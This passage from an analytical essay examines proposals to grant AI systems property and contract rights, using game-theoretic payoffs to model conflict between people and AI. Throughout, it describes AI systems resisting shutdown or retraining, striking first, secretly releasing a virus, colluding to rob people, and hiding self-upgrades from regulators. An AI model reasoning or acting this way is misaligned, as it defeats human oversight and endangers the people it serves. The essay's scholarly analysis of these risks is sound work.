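United Fruit's shareholders gained from the coup because the new government could return the land. The coup would have been worth much less to them if an independent court had decided the company's compensation regardless of who governed. If such a court had guaranteed ITT 80% of the value of its Chilean assets, only about $21 million would have depended on who was in power. The $1 million offer would then have paid off only if it raised the chance of a friendly government by nearly five percentage points.

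The same approach works against rent-seeking. If the law requires an open auction for every import licence, ministers can't give licences to importers they favour, so importers have less reason to keep the government weak or help a rival take over.

These limits also restrict governments that have good reasons to redistribute property. A guarantee of 80% would have made land reform more expensive for an elected president such as Arbenz. Fixed spending limits could stop a new government from repairing what its predecessor neglected.

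Limits on what a new government can give away are weakest after a coup, when they matter most. Olson points out that an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because the autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. The limits therefore need an enforcer outside the government's control. A foreign court could enforce them by seizing the assets of a company that accepted stolen property, but only if the company had assets within the court's reach.

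## Property and contract rights for AI systems

United Fruit and ITT owned property abroad, so a government could threaten to take it and a court could reassure them by guaranteeing compensation. Neither approach works on an AI agent, because it cannot legally own anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make people safer, because an AI with something to lose would have less reason to fight for control. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or deserve these rights.

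The proposal concerns future systems that have goals people don't share, can anticipate how people will respond, and are roughly as capable as people, so either side might win a conflict. The case for it rests on game theory and human precedents, and nobody has tested it on such an AI.

### Why each side would strike first

Under current law an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and the police and courts support the owner against anyone who interferes. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would gain from replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Once replaced, the AI can't achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. A limited attack would leave the other side able to retaliate, so an attacker does best to disable its opponent permanently.

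Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two network users. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and so, like Stigler's thief, loses nothing more by doing something worse.

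The result depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem of this kind to solve. They acknowledge that the situation might instead resemble a game in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to attack.

### Protection from mistreatment

A law could forbid owners to delete an AI but still let them make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an exploited AI that obeys then gets 1,500 instead of 0, and the people who exploit it get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people exploit it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. The result is peace, but people would endanger themselves by treating the AI more kindly, because an AI left alone could gain 5,000 by attacking.

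This peace is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it will fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and it will attack them. A one-sided attack that brings 5,000 can cover both amounts. If it brings 3,999, no law of this kind can keep the peace.

An AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. People could raise their payoff from 3,500 to 5,000 by repealing the law and attacking an obedient AI. An AI that expects this has the same reason to strike first as it had without the law.

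### Repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to work better because trade benefits both sides. Suppose goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, and the price is 3. If nobody can enforce the deal, the buyer gains by taking the goods without paying, and the seller gains by taking the money without delivering. Neither trusts the other, so they don't trade. If a court enforces the deal, the trade goes ahead, and the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3.

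A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary deals are small enough for courts to handle. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. At present it could not enforce that deal, and its owner could confiscate the computing time. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns. It also needs the right to sue people who deliberately damage it, because otherwise they could extort its earnings by threatening damage.

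If each trade brings each side 3, both have 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather trade. They leave out discounting and say that it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough or trade often enough. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, they must trade about 84 times a year for all their future trades to be worth 5,000 today. With a factor of 0.8, they must trade about 334 times a year. Below these rates, even an endless series of trades is worth less than an attack.

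The model also assumes that an attacker gives up everything it has earned from trade. In a three-round version, each trade brings 4 and a one-sided attack brings 10 in total, so an AI that trades throughout gets 12 and does not attack. If it could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds and attack in the third, it would finish with 18. Trade therefore protects people only while the AI expects to gain enough from future trade, regardless of how much it has already gained.

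Each side must also trust the other, because an AI that expects an attack still gets more by attacking (1,000 instead of 0). Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough, but if it is worth only 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. To build that trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still simply take the AI's work, because giving up that option is more convincing than a promise.

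The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The people in these studies could not copy themselves or quickly become far stronger than their trading partners, as an AI might.

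### Open bargaining and shared law

The writer Matthew Barnett supports the proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He adds that an AI that fears modification has a reason to hide its goals, whereas one with legal rights could say what it wants and bargain for it. If AI systems turned out to share people's goals, the policy would do little harm, because they could give their income to the people they wanted to help. Barnett would also keep some security controls on AI systems.

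In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared this to preventing burglary by giving the burglars the money. Wherever the legal limits are set, some AI systems will gain by breaking them. Barnett replied with the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If theft would probably get it shut down, it can make more paperclips by trading honestly. Byrnes answered that it might make still more by both trading and secretly releasing a virus.

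Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and could double it by releasing a virus that kills the people who mismanage their side of a contract. It has a 40% chance of getting caught, in which case it loses everything. Releasing the virus is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 on average, which is more than the 100 it already has, so the AI gains by doing it. Its property gives it something to lose, but not enough to deter it. Making the AI richer would not help if its gain grew in proportion to its wealth. To deter it, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50%.

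Buck Shlegeris, who advocates security controls for untrustworthy AI, would like companies to pay AI systems and also prevent them from misusing their access, as employers do with staff. Barnett objects that pay is useless to an AI if its owner can take the money back or switch the AI off.

The economist Robin Hanson began to make a broader case for law in 2009. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares living in a future with very capable AI to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people look for low prices and protection from theft, and they don't need the residents to share their values. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already live in peace with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. Hanson wants people and AI systems to live among each other, under institutions that treat them as similarly as possible.

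*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that people would be far better off with an AI that wanted them to be happy than with one that merely traded with them. That is a good reason to try to build such an AI, but law would still matter if the attempt failed or if nobody could tell whether it had succeeded.

### When one side expects to grow weaker

Even a bargain that benefits both sides today can fail if one side expects to become much weaker. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both better off. For example, if a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects to get 40%. Both should prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40%.

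Fearon gives two main reasons why states may still fight. They may misrepresent their strength, so they cannot agree on what a fair settlement is. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side can't be trusted to keep the settlement later.

Suppose people and an AI share resources worth 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 in a war, and the winner takes all the resources from then on. People would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.1 in the second period, because the AI is growing stronger. If people fight now, their expected total is 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

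If people choose peace, the AI can offer them all 100 in the first period. In the second, it could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 80. That leaves people at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to them, and they fight now even though the AI has offered all it can today.

The AI expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from that war. Both sides would gain from a deal that gave people 135 and the AI 65. But people would have to receive 35 of their 135 in the second period, and by then the AI would do better to fight than to give up more than 20.

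The table shows how separate changes to the example affect the most that people can get from peace.

| Change | Most that people can get from peace | Can peace beat the 130 from war? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | No |
| People's later chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 140 | Yes |
| People have a guaranteed later share of 35 | 135 | Yes |
| A later war costs the AI 30 instead of 10 | 140 | Yes |
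| Trade adds 20 to the second period if there is peace | 140 | Yes |

A slower shift in power helps because the AI has less to gain from a later war. People break even when their later chance of winning is 0.2. A guaranteed share helps only if the AI can't take it back by force, so a court that the AI could overthrow is not enough.

Salib and Goldstein suggest two of the other changes. People could build a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, so that war would do more harm to the AI than to people. They also argue that trading makes a preventive war less attractive because fighting would destroy the gains from trade. In this example, any gain above 10 in the second period makes peace possible.

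But the table shows the most that people could get, and an AI with a strong bargaining position might offer much less. In the original example, people expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war in the second period, so they would have little reason to refuse even a very small offer.

Powell (2006) finds that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. People might attack an AI from both motives at once, to stop it growing stronger and because they expect it to attack first.

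### An AI that could take everything

Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that could defeat people without losing anything would have no need to trade with them. But they argue that such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because it would need to win with almost no risk and before people could destroy the resources it wanted.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a simple test for when an AI seems to gain from theft. If land is worth 100 to an AI and costs 10 to steal, the AI gains by taking it unless the human owner could produce more than 90 with it. By this test, an AI that uses land much better than people do would usually gain from stealing it.

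Hanson's argument implies that if AI systems rely on the same property law among themselves, an AI that steals from people also weakens the law that protects its own property. Suppose an AI owns 1,000 and would gain 5 from a general seizure of human property. If the seizure makes it one percentage point more likely that stronger AI systems will later take everything it owns, its expected loss of 10 exceeds its gain, and it should oppose the seizure.

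Byrnes expects capable AI systems to avoid this problem by agreeing to rob only people. If they all trust that the seizure will stop there, the added risk might be only 0.1 percentage points. The AI would then lose 1 on average and gain 5, so it would join in. Barnett replies that AI systems might still want to protect weaker agents, because newer systems could one day rob them too. This requires AI systems to see people as part of the same group, which is a good reason to follow Hanson's advice and draw few legal distinctions between people and AI.

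### When human labour is worth little

Trade could continue even if AI systems were better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI with too few advanced chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work.

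Property and contract rights don't give an AI a reason to trade with people if human workers use up a resource the AI is short of. Suppose energy is scarce, and a job takes the AI one unit of energy while a person needs three units to live and do the same job. Hiring the person wastes two units. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the whole energy supply and let people starve.

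Even where people can still find work, they may earn too little to live on. Hanson notes that this happened to most horses when cars replaced them. Smaller gains from trade also make peace less secure. If each trade yielded a gain of 0.3 instead of 3, two sides with a discount factor of 0.95 would need about 834 trades a year instead of 84 to make trade worth more than an attack.

Hanson answers that people could live on savings even if their labour were worth nothing. Modest savings would be enough if interest rates stayed high and property rights were secure. But Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's reason to respect property rights comes from continuing gains from trade. People who lived on savings would have to rely instead on AI systems needing the law for their own dealings.

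### Wealth and influence over the law

AI systems that could own property could also use it to change the rules. Byrnes expects them to lobby for lower taxes and weaker pollution limits, as companies do. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that societies have learned to get useful work out of selfish companies. Byrnes replied that the people who run companies need clean air themselves, whereas AI systems do not. An AI that owned a large share of the economy would have an encompassing interest in keeping production high, but that interest would not give it a reason to keep the air breathable once production no longer depended on people.

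Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. AI systems would have no general right to privacy and no right to copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AI systems. Contract rights can exist without voting rights, since foreign companies and non-citizens in the United States have enforceable contracts but can't vote in federal elections.

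Rights make these duties enforceable, because an AI that owns property can pay a fine. The fine has to reflect the power the AI would gain from breaking the rule, since the immediate harm may be zero. Suppose a secret upgrade raises an AI's chance of gaining 5,000 through a later takeover by one percentage point. The upgrade is worth 50 to the AI, so if regulators have a 20% chance of detecting it, the fine must exceed 250 to deter it.

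Rights might still let a moderately powerful AI become strong enough to win a war it would once have lost. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because they expect an early conflict if people withhold the rights. They expect that conflict because they model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If security controls could contain such an AI for long enough, withholding rights might avoid both the early war and the later one, and the case for granting them would be much weaker.

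### Losing ground without violence

People could also lose most of their economic power without any AI breaking the law. Barnett compares this to immigration, which can make existing residents richer while reducing their share of political and economic power. Shlegeris is mainly worried about AI systems that seize power illegally, but would still be scared of systems that obeyed every law. A guarantee that these systems would also never lie would resolve most of that remaining concern.

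Suppose people earn 100 in total today. AI systems then arrive, human income doubles to 200, and the AI systems earn 9,800. People can buy more food and medicine, but they now earn only 2% of all income. If the price of coastal land has tripled, they can afford a third less of it than before. Hanson observes that this problem gets worse as the tastes of people and AI systems become more alike, so people would be better off in this respect if AI systems did not want coastal land.

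AI systems would also outspend people on everything else that money influences, including research and political campaigns. Barnett would accept a smaller role for people in return for something like a comfortable retirement. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might refuse that exchange, however high the income. Property rights for AI systems would not slow this loss of influence and would probably speed it up.

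### Law and opinion in late 2026

Current law is far from the proposal, and some US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law forbids the state to grant it, and Utah's *Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) forbid government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws matter because contract and property law in the United States is mostly state law. A company can still hold money that an AI manages, but the company's owners can take the money back, so the AI gains no secure stake.

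Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The objection is especially strong for penalties that work only if they fall on an owner. If an AI that owned itself caused 1,000 in damage but had only 100, its victims would have no owner to sue for the remaining 900. A legislature could require insurance or keep the developer liable, but a liable developer would want to keep control of the AI, including the power to switch it off.

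Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called protecting AI welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters. His argument does not directly answer Salib and Goldstein's case for property rights, which does not assume that AI systems have any welfare. Barnett (2025), in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, likewise distinguishes between protecting AI systems from harm and letting them act for themselves.

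But Suleyman's concern about control applies to property rights too, because an owner could no longer freely switch off an AI able to sue. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to override the rights after a frightening attack or a failed takeover. But if people can withdraw the rights that easily, an AI has less reason to rely on them, and the commitment problem returns.
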